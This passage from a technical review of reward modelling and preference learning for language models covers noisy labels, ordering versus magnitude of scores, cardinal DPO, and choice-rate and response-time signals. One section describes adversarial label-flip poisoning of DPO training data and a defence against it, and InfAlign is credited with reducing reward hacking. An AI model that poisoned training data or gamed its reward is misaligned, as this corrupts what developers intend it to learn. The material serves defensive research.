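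Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested a harsher case in *When Human Preferences Flip*. They used two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, and removed the closest pairs from UltraFeedback to make its labels cleaner. A noise model then gave each pair a flip probability based on features such as response length. They adjusted the model so that a chosen share of pairs had a probability above 0.8, and reversed the labels of those pairs. The wrong labels were therefore concentrated on certain kinds of pair, where they outnumbered the correct ones.

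Their own method, flipping-aware DPO, trains a small model alongside the policy to estimate each pair's flip probability $\varepsilon_x$, and fits the policy to the recorded probability $\varepsilon_x+(1-2\varepsilon_x)p$. When the estimate exceeds one half, the training step moves the policy toward the response that the label rejected. The table shows how often Pythia-1B, a small language model, ranked clean test pairs correctly after training.

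| Method and dataset | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, HH_Golden | 98.9% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
| Robust DPO, HH_Golden | 96.8% | 87.8% | 56.8% |
| Flipping-aware DPO, HH_Golden | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Robust DPO, UltraFeedback | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Flipping-aware DPO, UltraFeedback | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

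Robust DPO, which assumes a constant error rate, did worse than a coin flip on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped. Response quality could fall even faster than ranking accuracy. On HH_Golden, an AI judge preferred the DPO model's responses to those of the model before preference training 87% of the time with no added flips, but only 34% of the time with 10% of labels flipped. Randomly flipping 40% of labels had lowered the Llama model's result by five points. The models and datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but a difference this large suggests that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. UltraFeedback is an exception, since DPO's win rate there fell only from 67% to 64% when 40% of labels were flipped.

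The recovery is impressive and also held for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but it depends on assumptions that real labels may not satisfy. A recorded probability of 0.74 could come from $p = 0.9$ with 20% flips or from $p = 0.1$ with 80% flips, so the method has to assume that flips depend in a simple way on a few known features. Xu and colleagues used length both to simulate the noise and to estimate it, although they deliberately left other features out of the estimate. They proved that their method recovers the clean preferences if the flip probabilities are right, and that it learns the flip probabilities quickly if the preferences are right. In practice it has to learn both together, and the result depends on where it starts. With 20% flips on HH_Golden, skipping the flip model's initial training period cut accuracy from 98.6% to 85.0%.

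Another approach uses outside knowledge of what judges can assess. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusted the Bradley-Terry model for how well each judge's feedback was likely to match the judge's true preferences. Where judges were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models put more weight on factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

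### When an adversary chooses the flips

An adversary can put wrong labels where they do the most damage, so a defence can't assume that the errors follow a particular pattern. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) designed a defence for DPO in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They studied a simplified policy in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. Reversing a label then changes that pair's contribution to each training step by a fixed amount, proportional to the distance between the two responses' features. This amount is the same whichever response the label favours, so developers can calculate before training how much each label could distort a training step if it were wrong, without knowing which labels are wrong.

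The defence removes the $K$ pairs with the largest potential effect, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of flips. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight. Yang and his co-authors proved a limit on how far each training step can deviate from the step on the full, clean dataset, whichever $K$ labels the adversary reverses. For removal, with $N$ pairs, the limit is

$$\frac{K\delta + S}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

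where $S$ is the total potential effect of the removed pairs and $\delta$ is the largest potential effect among those that remain. The first term is the cost of discarding good data, and the second is the harm that the remaining flips can still do. If training stays within a bounded region, the final policy also stays within a fixed distance of the one that clean labels would have produced.

The test of the defence used 160,000 pairs, with 30% of the labels reversed. When the flips fell on the pairs with the largest potential effect, removing those pairs reduced the distance from the clean policy by 88%. When the flips were chosen to steer the policy towards a particular target, the distance was only 9% smaller with both removal and a penalty for moving away from the reference policy than with the penalty alone.

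Developers also have to choose $K$ without knowing how many labels are wrong. If they set it too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if they set it too high, they throw away more good data than necessary. Collecting more labels doesn't help if the adversary can reverse the same share of them, because the limit depends on the ratio of $K$ to $N$. But with constant flips, the error keeps shrinking as more labels are collected.

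## Which training methods need only the order

Wrong labels can distort the distances between scores without changing their order, as constant flips do. Whether this does harm depends on how developers use the scores, because only some training methods produce the same policy from any two reward models that rank the responses alike. The second premise, that the distortion is harmless because the order alone determines which policy is best, can be relied on only for those methods.

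### Order consistency

Sun and colleagues give the fullest defence of the premise. Their condition, order consistency, means that $\hat r = h(r)$, where $\hat r$ is the learned score, $r$ is the true value and $h$ can be any strictly increasing function.

They compare reward models to ordinary classifiers, which are often overconfident but still useful because they pick the right category. A reward model, they argue, likewise has to rank responses reliably but doesn't have to predict how often judges would prefer one to another. Developers who use the Bradley-Terry model try to do both, which may be a harder problem than they need to solve.

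In practice, developers can only check how often a reward model agrees with the labels. Sun et al. proved that a reward model that matches nearly all the labels also closely matches the true order, provided the judges are right more than 90% of the time on most pairs. The agreement rates reported earlier suggest that judges are right 83% to 89% of the time.

The guarantee is also weak. If judges are right at least 97.4% of the time on 95% of pairs, and the reward model matches 99.5% of the labels, the theorem guarantees the correct order on only 65% of pairs. Simple counting gives a stronger bound, because the model can be wrong only where the label is wrong or the model disagrees with the label, which is at most 6% of pairs.

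In over 12,000 experimental runs, Sun and his co-authors compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers that take one response at a time, predict whether it won its comparison, and use the log-odds of winning as its score. An existing reward model labeled the comparisons, which let the researchers vary the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased, and they did better overall.

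To test each reward model, the researchers had a language model write 500 responses to a prompt and kept the one with the highest score. They chose this over reinforcement learning partly because 12,000 separate training runs would have required too much computation. But picking the top response uses only the order of the scores, so the experiment could not have detected any harm from distorted distances between them. The experiment is good evidence that classifiers can learn an order from noisy labels, but it does not show whether an order is enough for other methods.

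### One order, two sets of scores

In the running example, responses A, B and C have true values of 0, 1 and 3, and the reference policy produces each with probability one third. Suppose one reward model scores them at their true values and another gives distorted scores of 0, 2.5 and 3, which keep the order but put B close to C.

Best-of-2 draws two responses and keeps the one with the higher score. It returns A only if both draws are A, which has probability 1/9. It returns C if at least one draw is C, which has probability 5/9, and it returns B in the remaining 3/9 of cases. The distances between scores don't affect these probabilities, so both reward models give the same result. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model with the correct order is optimal for best-of-n, so using the true values would do no better.

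In KL-regularised training, distances set the odds between responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(C)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\; e^{\,(r(C)-r(B))/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, C is 7.4 times as likely as B under the true scores but only 1.6 times as likely under the distorted scores. The table gives the probabilities of A, B and C under each method, with the average true value in brackets.

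| Method | Scores 0, 1, 3 | Scores 0, 2.5, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.11, 0.33, 0.56 (2.00) | 0.11, 0.33, 0.56 (2.00) |
| KL-regularised training, $\beta = 1$ | 0.04, 0.11, 0.84 (2.65) | 0.03, 0.37, 0.60 (2.18) |
| Maximising the score with no penalty | 0, 0, 1 (3.00) | 0, 0, 1 (3.00) |

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) state in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still lead to different policies. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change the policy, and multiplying all scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it.

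A developer could therefore try to compensate for the distorted scores by lowering $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.32$, the distorted scores also yield an average true value of 2.65, but the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.64 instead of 0.57. The true values give the highest possible average for any given KL divergence, so every distortion other than a shift or a rescaling lowers the average true value at the same divergence.

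DPO aims at the same policy, so it also depends on distances. Distances between responses to the same prompt aren't enough for a developer who wants to keep only responses above a fixed standard, because that requires an absolute scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds labels of good, normal and bad to preference data for this reason.

The order is enough for best-of-n, and for maximising the score with no penalty if training runs to the end. It is not enough for KL-regularised training or DPO, the methods developers mostly use to change the model itself. Even with the first two methods, trading off one prompt against another depends on how far apart the scores are, and best-of-n with a large $n$ can select the rare responses that a reward model overrates.

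### Replacing scores with win rates

Developers can make KL-regularised training depend only on the order by transforming the scores first. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each score with the probability that the response beats a random response from the reference policy, counting a tie as half a win. In the example, these win rates are 1/6 for A, 1/2 for B and 5/6 for C. Both reward models give the same win rates because an increasing transformation doesn't change which of two responses scores higher. With $\beta = 0.2$ and either reward model, the trained policy gives C 82% of the time and has an average true value of 2.60.

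If we take the logarithm of the win rate and set $\beta = 1$, training multiplies each response's original probability by its win rate and rescales. This gives 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, exactly the best-of-2 policy. For larger $n$, setting $\beta = 1/(n-1)$ comes close to best-of-n as long as each response is rare.

In the *InfAlign* experiments, training on plain win rates did as well as the leading methods at producing responses that beat the old model's, and did better on helpfulness and harmlessness. It also reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without producing better responses.

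The premise still doesn't hold, though, because the method still uses distances, which now come from the reference policy. The gap in win rate between two neighbours in the ranking is the average of their probabilities under that policy, so it would stay at one third in the example whether C was worth 3 or 300. If developers want the new model to win as many comparisons as possible, the order is all they need. But if they want the highest average true value, win rates are only a guess at the magnitudes, and a poor one when a rare response is either slightly or enormously better than a common one. The same applies to the ranks that Choi and colleagues used in *GOPO*.

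### A correct order can teach slowly

The comparison so far concerns the policy that training would eventually reach. Developers usually stop reinforcement learning after a few passes through the prompts, so how fast the policy improves also matters.

They mostly use policy-gradient methods, which sample responses, raise the probability of those that score above the policy's average and lower the probability of the rest. In the simplest version, each response $y$ has its own parameter, and each step changes that parameter in proportion to

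$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score under the current policy. The distorted scores change the direction of one of these updates. Under the true scores, B's score of 1 is below the average of 1.33, so training begins by making B less likely. Under the distorted scores, B's score of 2.5 is above the average of 1.83, so training makes B more likely, even though the order is correct.

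If all the scores lie close together, every update is small. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

They proved that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, so reducing the variance a thousandfold raises this minimum tenfold. Low variance makes the gradient small. It also makes the higher derivatives small, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly once training starts. The proof covers policies that generate text one token at a time, as language models do, but assumes tiny steps and exact gradients.

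A reward model can rank responses correctly and still have almost no variance in its scores during training. Suppose scores must lie between −1 and 1, and a reward model gives responses A, B and C scores of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.93. Only a terrible response that the policy almost never produces scores −1. The ranking is perfect and the scores span nearly the whole range, but the responses sampled in training get almost identical scores.

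Razin and his co-authors used this kind of construction to show that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model is arbitrarily slow. Another reward model gets almost every pair wrong but teaches quickly, because it scores one good response far above all the others. (This result is for the simplified policies in which each response has its own parameter.)

They then tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, standing in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. On a common scale, the compressed model had a variance of 0.11 and ranked every pair correctly. The other five had variances from 0.31 to 0.63 but ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly.

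The true reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on an inaccurate reward model worked better than training on ArmoRM itself, which had a variance of 0.26. Across the six models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and a combined measure of accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

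The negative correlation with accuracy shouldn't be taken as typical, because it comes from only six models, one of which the researchers built to make the point. The inaccurate models also lost their advantage with longer training, as the true reward they produced levelled off sooner and could fall. Policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward while moving less from the reference policy. In a second experiment with four publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. Which of the four worked best depended on the language model being trained.

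Multiplying the scores by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, but this is a poor remedy because it would also amplify the noise in the gradients, which developers estimate from a limited sample of responses. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying the scores didn't change the pattern.

Dividing each prompt's scores by their spread, a common form of normalisation, has a similar drawback. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes this problem in image generators, whose reward models give nearly equal scores to different images for the same prompt. Normalisation turns these tiny, meaningless differences into large updates, so the scores keep rising while the images get worse.

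A safer approach may be to choose prompts on which scores already vary. *MMR1* (2025) does this and proves that, for a basic policy-gradient method, the expected improvement from an update on a prompt is at least proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards.

### When a wrong order teaches faster

Even training on the true values can be slow. Suppose the policy starts by giving A 80% of the time, B 19% and C 1%. The average true value is 0.22, and by the update rule above, B's parameter grows about five times as fast as C's because B is much more common. C therefore becomes less likely relative to B, although C is the better response and its score is correct. If a reward model wrongly scored B at 0, no higher than A, C would become more likely relative to B from the first step.

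*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group, proves this. When the best response is rare enough at the start, training on the true reward can get stuck on a mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time. Giving that mediocre response the lowest possible score avoids the delay. In the paper's simulations, the best response was worth 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy first stalled on the mediocre response, and it stalled longer when the best response was rarer at the start. When the researchers gave the mediocre response −1 instead, the policy moved directly to the best one.

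Other ranking errors have little effect. If a reward model misranks two responses that both score below the policy's average, training will usually lower the probability of both. If a response is very rare at the start of training, its score has little effect for a while.

These results suggest that the share of correctly ranked pairs is a poor guide to how well a reward model will train a policy. Shang and her co-authors tested this with 13 reward models and four language models of one to three billion parameters, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. They also designed a version of ranking accuracy that doesn't count a mistake when the policy's average score is higher than the scores of all the worse responses. This version usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but no version's correlation with that gain reached 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

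The same problem arises when a program checks the responses instead of a judge. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, another small language model, on prompts with two formatting requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. Giving half a point for each requirement ranks the responses more finely than giving one point only when both are met. But when the model already met one requirement much more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing scoring could teach it both. With other pairs, only half points worked, so developers need to know what the model can already do before they choose between the two.

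## Trade-offs and strength of preference

Developers train one model for all prompts, so a change that improves the response to one prompt can worsen the response to another. When no available model gives the best response to every prompt, developers have to decide which improvements to give up, and they can't decide this from the order of the responses within each prompt. This is the main objection to the second premise, that the true order determines which policy is best. The objection applies even to training methods that need only the order on any single prompt.

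Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. One model removes a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. A second model leaves the error in but has better spelling and style on the other two prompts, an improvement worth 0.2 units per prompt. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although its total gain is 250 times smaller.

### What comparisons within prompts leave out

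Whitfill and Slocum proved that no training method can always solve this problem if it receives only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. For some set of available models and some preference the developer could have among them, every such method fails to return the model the developer likes best. This holds even with unlimited, error-free labels.

Suppose that only two models are available and that they differ on just two prompts. Model 1 is better on the first prompt and model 2 is better on the second. Two developers agree on this and on every other comparison within a prompt. But one cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Both developers would label every pair the same way, so the method would get the same data from each and return the same model, which would be the wrong one for one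 of them.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often comparisons lead to a bad choice. If one available model gives the best response to every prompt, there is nothing to trade off and the order of preference is enough. There may be no such model because capacity is limited, or because of the KL penalty, which Whitfill and Slocum treat as a limit on which models are available. Under a tight limit, even a model with unlimited capacity can't move far from the reference policy on every prompt, so the developer has to choose the prompts where moving is worth most.

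To see whether such trade-offs happen in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out pairs during a DPO run. The average fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. This is only suggestive evidence of trade-offs, because noisy labels or poor generalisation could also raise the loss on some pairs, even if the model had the capacity to improve on all of them.

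### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask labellers for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Money gives all prompts a common scale, on which one five-dollar improvement is worth five one-dollar improvements. They then changed the DPO loss so that training tries to match this amount, $w$, as well as the direction:

$$\big(\hat r(x,y') - \hat r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

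Here $\hat r$ is the score that DPO derives from the policy's probabilities, and $w$ is the stated value of moving from response $y$ to response $y'$. The method is called cardinal DPO.

Five labellers supplied more than 25,000 of these amounts and reported that each judgement took about 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. One of the highest amounts, 6.34, was for preferring a full answer about data structures to a response that was only a spreadsheet error message. One of the lowest, 0.13, was for choosing between two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family".

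Nobody actually paid anything, and some labellers used a reference improvement as the unit instead of money. Each training pair had only one labeller, and in a separate check labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum adjusted for labellers who named generally higher or lower amounts by dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation. (Whether this makes strength comparable across people is a separate question.)

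Whitfill and Slocum ran three experiments. The theorem doesn't need experimental support, but experiments can show how often the problem matters and whether stated amounts help.

The first is the closest to the theorem. Labellers saw two models that differed on only three prompts. They compared the responses to each prompt, stated amounts, and then said which model they preferred overall. Each training method could choose any mixture of the two models, and the researchers counted it as correct if it put more weight on the model the labeller preferred. Over 401 cases, cardinal DPO was correct 90.3% of the time and ordinary DPO 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which cardinal DPO got 44 right and ordinary DPO 16. (Both could be right if the labeller was indifferent.)

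This is good evidence that the amounts contain useful information the comparisons lack. It also shows that direction alone usually led to the right choice, at least with three prompts. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers piloted several ways of organising the labelling and expanded the one that looked promising.

In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the labellers, and the researchers trained the language model Mistral-7B. Ordinary DPO used only which response in each pair had the higher reward, while cardinal DPO also used the exact difference. Cardinal DPO earned a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after more than 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large differences in reward.

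So exact magnitudes help a lot when developers have them, but people can't supply them. The simulation also put ordinary DPO at an unusual disadvantage, because the reward model's labels were perfectly consistent whether the difference was tiny or huge. Real judges are less consistent when the difference is small.

The third experiment trained the same language model on the labellers' amounts. The table shows how often each method favoured the preferred response on held-out pairs, and its win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark. Another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

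| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs weighted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since cardinal DPO lost accuracy on style and gained some on substance. But the evidence is weak. Both methods were close to chance on the pairs overall, both win rates are very low, and Whitfill and Slocum give no standard errors for these results. The strength of the KL penalty also mattered more than the choice of method. With $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred response 65% of the time and ordinary DPO 50%, while with $\beta$ at 0.25 both favoured it 34% of the time.

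### Comparisons between gambles

One reply to the theorem is that better-or-worse judgements can reveal magnitude if judges compare gambles. This idea comes from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built on consistency axioms in the 1940s. If someone's preferences between gambles satisfy these axioms, we can give each outcome a value such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average value. These values are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

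In the running example, suppose a judge can have B for certain, or a gamble that gives C with probability $q$ and A otherwise. If the judge is indifferent when $q$ is one third, then

$$v(B) = \tfrac13\, v(C) + \tfrac23\, v(A)$$

With A at 0 and B at 1, this puts C at 3, its true value. If C were worth 300, the judge would be indifferent when $q$ was 1 in 300. The judge never has to state a number, because the developer can vary $q$ and ask each time which option is better. If each answer halves the range of possible values, seven answers locate $q$ to within one percentage point. Real judges make mistakes, so they would have to answer more questions.

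*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extended this result to tasks with several steps. It showed that preferences between gambles determine the reward function up to changes that leave all those preferences the same. It also noted that when the environment involves chance, error-free comparisons of outcomes that are certain are not enough to find the best policy, because the policy has to choose between gambles.

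However, Whitfill and Slocum's theorem still applies when comparisons include gambles between responses to a single prompt. The two developers in the proof also agree on all such gambles, and differ only in how much each prompt matters to them. The table shows what remains unknown after each type of comparison, even with unlimited, error-free answers.

| What judges compare | What remains unknown |
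|---|---|
| Responses to the same prompt | The distances between responses, on every prompt |
| Gambles over responses to the same prompt | How much one prompt matters compared with another |
| Gambles or whole models that span prompts | Nothing that affects the choice between models |

In the medical example, a developer with the stated values would be indifferent between a guaranteed improvement in style on one prompt and a 1 in 500 chance of removing the medical error on another. A judge could also compare whole models, as in Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) describes evaluators who compare several responses from each of two policies and decide which policy is better on average. If the responses cover several prompts, the evaluators have to weigh the prompts against each other.

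So the theorem limits what developers can learn from the comparisons they usually collect, but it doesn't show that they need numerical ratings. The alternatives are harder for judges, though. Few people could reliably weigh a 1 in 500 chance, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two full chatbots.

Choices between gambles may also depend on the judge's attitude to risk. A cautious judge might want at least an even chance of C before giving up B, and the calculation would then put C at 2 instead of 3. *Expected utility* (2002) calls Maurice Allais the most prominent critic of expected utility theory. He argued in 1953 that strength of preference and attitudes to uncertainty need separate measurement. The distinction may matter less for training. A policy is itself a gamble over responses, so a developer's caution can reasonably affect which policy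 is best.

### What inconsistent choices reveal

Judges' inconsistency may also provide information about strength of preference. A developer who knew that judges pick B over A 73% of the time and C over A 95% of the time could use the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the gaps of 1 and 3. If judges never made mistakes, both rates would be 100% and the labels would show only the order.

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes perfectly consistent labels. If the same formula holds on every prompt, we can even use choice rates to compare the sizes of improvements on different prompts.

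The economist Gerard Debreu gave general conditions for recovering strength from choice rates in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). The aim is to find values $u$ such that a larger difference in value always goes with a higher choice rate:

$$P(a,b) \ge P(c,d) \iff u(a)-u(b) \ge u(c)-u(d)$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, restate his conditions. The main one is that if people choose $a$ over $b$ at least as often as $c$ over $d$, they must also choose $a$ over $c$ at least as often as $b$ over $d$. The four cars described earlier break this rule, which is why no set of scores fits them. The other conditions require a continuous range of alternatives, so that choice rates vary without gaps or jumps. If all the conditions hold, the values are unique apart from the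 zero and the unit, and nobody has to assume a particular formula such as Bradley-Terry.

Skalse and colleagues similarly concluded that, with unlimited labels, choices with Bradley-Terry noise reveal more about the reward function than error-free choices do. They caution that this result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal magnitude.

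A more basic difficulty is that choice rates measure how reliably judges can tell which response is better, which can differ greatly from how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum point out that judges would nearly always reject both a response with an obvious spelling error and one with dangerously wrong medical advice. If both rejection rates are 99.9%, a Bradley-Terry model penalizes the two errors equally, by 6.9 points. If the medical error is harder to spot and judges reject it only 80% of the time, its penalty falls to 1.4 points, a fifth of the penalty for the spelling error.

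Davidson and Marschak had already noticed the problem in 1958. People always choose six cents over five cents and $50,000 over nothing. Equal choice rates would imply that the two differences have equal value, which they called intuitively absurd. They suggested leaving out choices that people always or never make, but did not work out how the theory would have to change.

Leaving out those choices would exclude many of the cases developers care about most, and near-certain choices are almost as uninformative. To estimate a gap with a standard error of half a point under the Bradley-Terry model, developers need about 20 labels if the gap is 1, 90 if it is 3 and 4,400 if it is 7. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) proved a general version of this in *Preference Learning with Response Time*. When a reward model that is a weighted sum of features learns only from choices, its error grows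 exponentially with the size of the true rewards.

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so developers can't tell how often people would prefer one response to the other in any single pair. A reward model that pools similar pairs learns only their average choice rate. It will learn the same penalty for trivial and dangerous factual errors unless it can distinguish them and the labels penalize them differently.

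Developers with limited data also have to assume a formula that links choice rates to gaps, and their estimates of the gaps depend on which formula they choose. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rate of 99.9% implies a gap 6.9 times as large as a rate of 73% does. If judges' errors instead follow a normal distribution, another common assumption, the same rates imply a gap only 5 times as large. In principle, the data can show which formula is right. If judges pick B over A 73% of the time and C over B 88% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that they will pick C over A 95.3% of the time, while the normal distribution predicts 96.4%. But distinguishing between these two predictions would take well over 1,000 labels on A and C alone.

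Whitfill and Slocum argue against the Bradley-Terry formula because their labellers' amounts don't follow the logistic distribution it implies. This argument is less convincing, because the formula describes how choices vary on a given pair, not how the size of the gap varies from pair to pair.

### Other ways to measure strength

The simplest alternative is to ask labellers whether the better response is slightly or significantly better. Developers can convert the answer into a margin $m$ and use it in the reward model's loss:

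$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

A larger margin pushes the two scores further apart. The grades are easy to collect, but their spacing is arbitrary. A grade of five need not be worth five times a grade of one, so developers can't add up grades across prompts the way they can add up money.

Collecting new grades for an existing dataset is expensive, so *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin et al., 2024) used agreement among simulated judges to set the margin. A language model judged each pair ten times, and the margin was 1 if all ten judgements agreed, 0.6 if they split eight to two and 0 if they split evenly. On 50 pairs from datasets the reward model had not trained on, its predictions correlated better with people's estimates of how many users would prefer each response, with the correlation rising from 0.38 to 0.49. On 100 pairs from datasets it had trained on, the correlation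 barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.75.

Labels of absolute quality can also have modest effects. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, adding labels of good, normal and bad raised the average score on three reward-model benchmarks by 0.3 to 1 point. However, the main reason to collect such labels is to learn how far apart responses are in quality, and benchmarks that count correct rankings would not measure much of that benefit.

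More detailed feedback can also be harder to give. In user studies reported in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), people found comparisons with an "about equal" option slightly but consistently easier than marking their preference on a scale. The scale did significantly better on quantitative measures, except that in one study the difference in reward achieved was not significant.

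*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids scales by asking labellers which of two pairs is easier to tell apart, then asking for a preference only on that pair. In the running example, a labeller might find C and B easier to tell apart than B and A, which would suggest that the step from B to C is larger. Enough of these answers can determine the values up to a choice of zero and unit, for the same reason that Debreu's choice rates can. The method showed potential for faster learning on standard benchmarks, particularly in control tasks.

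But it has the same problem as choice rates. A spelling error may be easier to see than a subtle medical error, so the answers could wrongly rank the spelling error as more important. Asking which difference matters more would address this, although labellers would then have to judge both pairs carefully.

Response times need no extra question. People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close. Sawarni and his co-authors use a standard psychological model of this, in which evidence builds up at a rate equal to the difference in value, $r$, plus random noise. The judge decides when the evidence reaches a threshold, $a$ in favour of one response or $-a$ in favour of the other. The model implies

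$$r = a\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the judge picks the first response and −1 otherwise, and $T$ is the decision time. If $a$ is one half, the choice rates are exactly those of the Bradley-Terry model. For gaps of 7 and 14, judges pick the better response 99.9% and 99.9999% of the time, which no realistic dataset could distinguish, but the larger gap halves the average decision time.

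Sawarni and colleagues proved that using response times removes the exponential growth in error. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports a related result for models that adapt to a new person from a few example judgements, without retraining. Such a model can't adapt correctly to every person from labels alone, but it can if it also has response times.

Both results depend on the psychological model being right. Real response times also depend on how fast a person reads, how long the answers are and how much checking they need. A judge might reject an answer for a spelling error in a second but take several minutes to find a dangerous dose in a medical answer. The model would then rate the spelling error as the more serious fault.

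Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, compared three of these signals on the MultiPref dataset, which has four labels for each pair. Their method uses a signal only to rank comparisons by strength of preference within groups where the signal should be comparable, such as comparisons by the same labeller, so it doesn't assume that the signal is proportional to strength. It then trains the reward model to produce larger score differences for the stronger preferences. In simulations with artificial response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

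On the real labels, response times didn't help, perhaps because they included the time labellers spent answering other questions about each pair. Using labellers' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four labellers raised the score by 3 points, and the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary model's final score.

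These results support using agreement as a practical signal, but developers who normally collect one label per pair would have to pay for several. The benchmark also measures only whether a reward model picks the better response, so a higher score doesn't show that the model has learned which improvements matter most. For example, labellers can all prefer the response without a spelling error even if none of them cares much about the error.

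## When people disagree

The theory of wrong labels assumes that every comparison has a correct answer, but some disagreement reflects different values rather than mistakes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats such disagreement as part of what a model should learn, not as noise to average away. Developers then have to decide whose preferences determine the correct sign.

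*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses two types of people to show that majority preference and average benefit can have opposite signs. Suppose that 70% of people value an option at +1 relative to the alternative, and 30% value it at −3. The average is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-3) = -0.2$, so people are better off on average with the alternative. If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the larger group picks the option 73% of the time and the smaller group 5% of the time. The option therefore wins 52.6% of comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the labels gives it a score of +0.10. Training then makes the option more likely, and collecting more labels doesn't correct this.

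Even a far stronger objection from the minority wouldn't change this. If the 30% valued the option at −300, the average would be about −89, but the option would still win 51.2% of comparisons.

### Why strong preferences count for less

The logistic function flattens out as differences grow. Someone who values the option at +1 picks it 23 percentage points more often than chance, and someone who values it at −3 picks it 45 points less often. The second person cares three times as much but has only about twice the effect on the win rate, and nobody can have an effect of more than 50 points.

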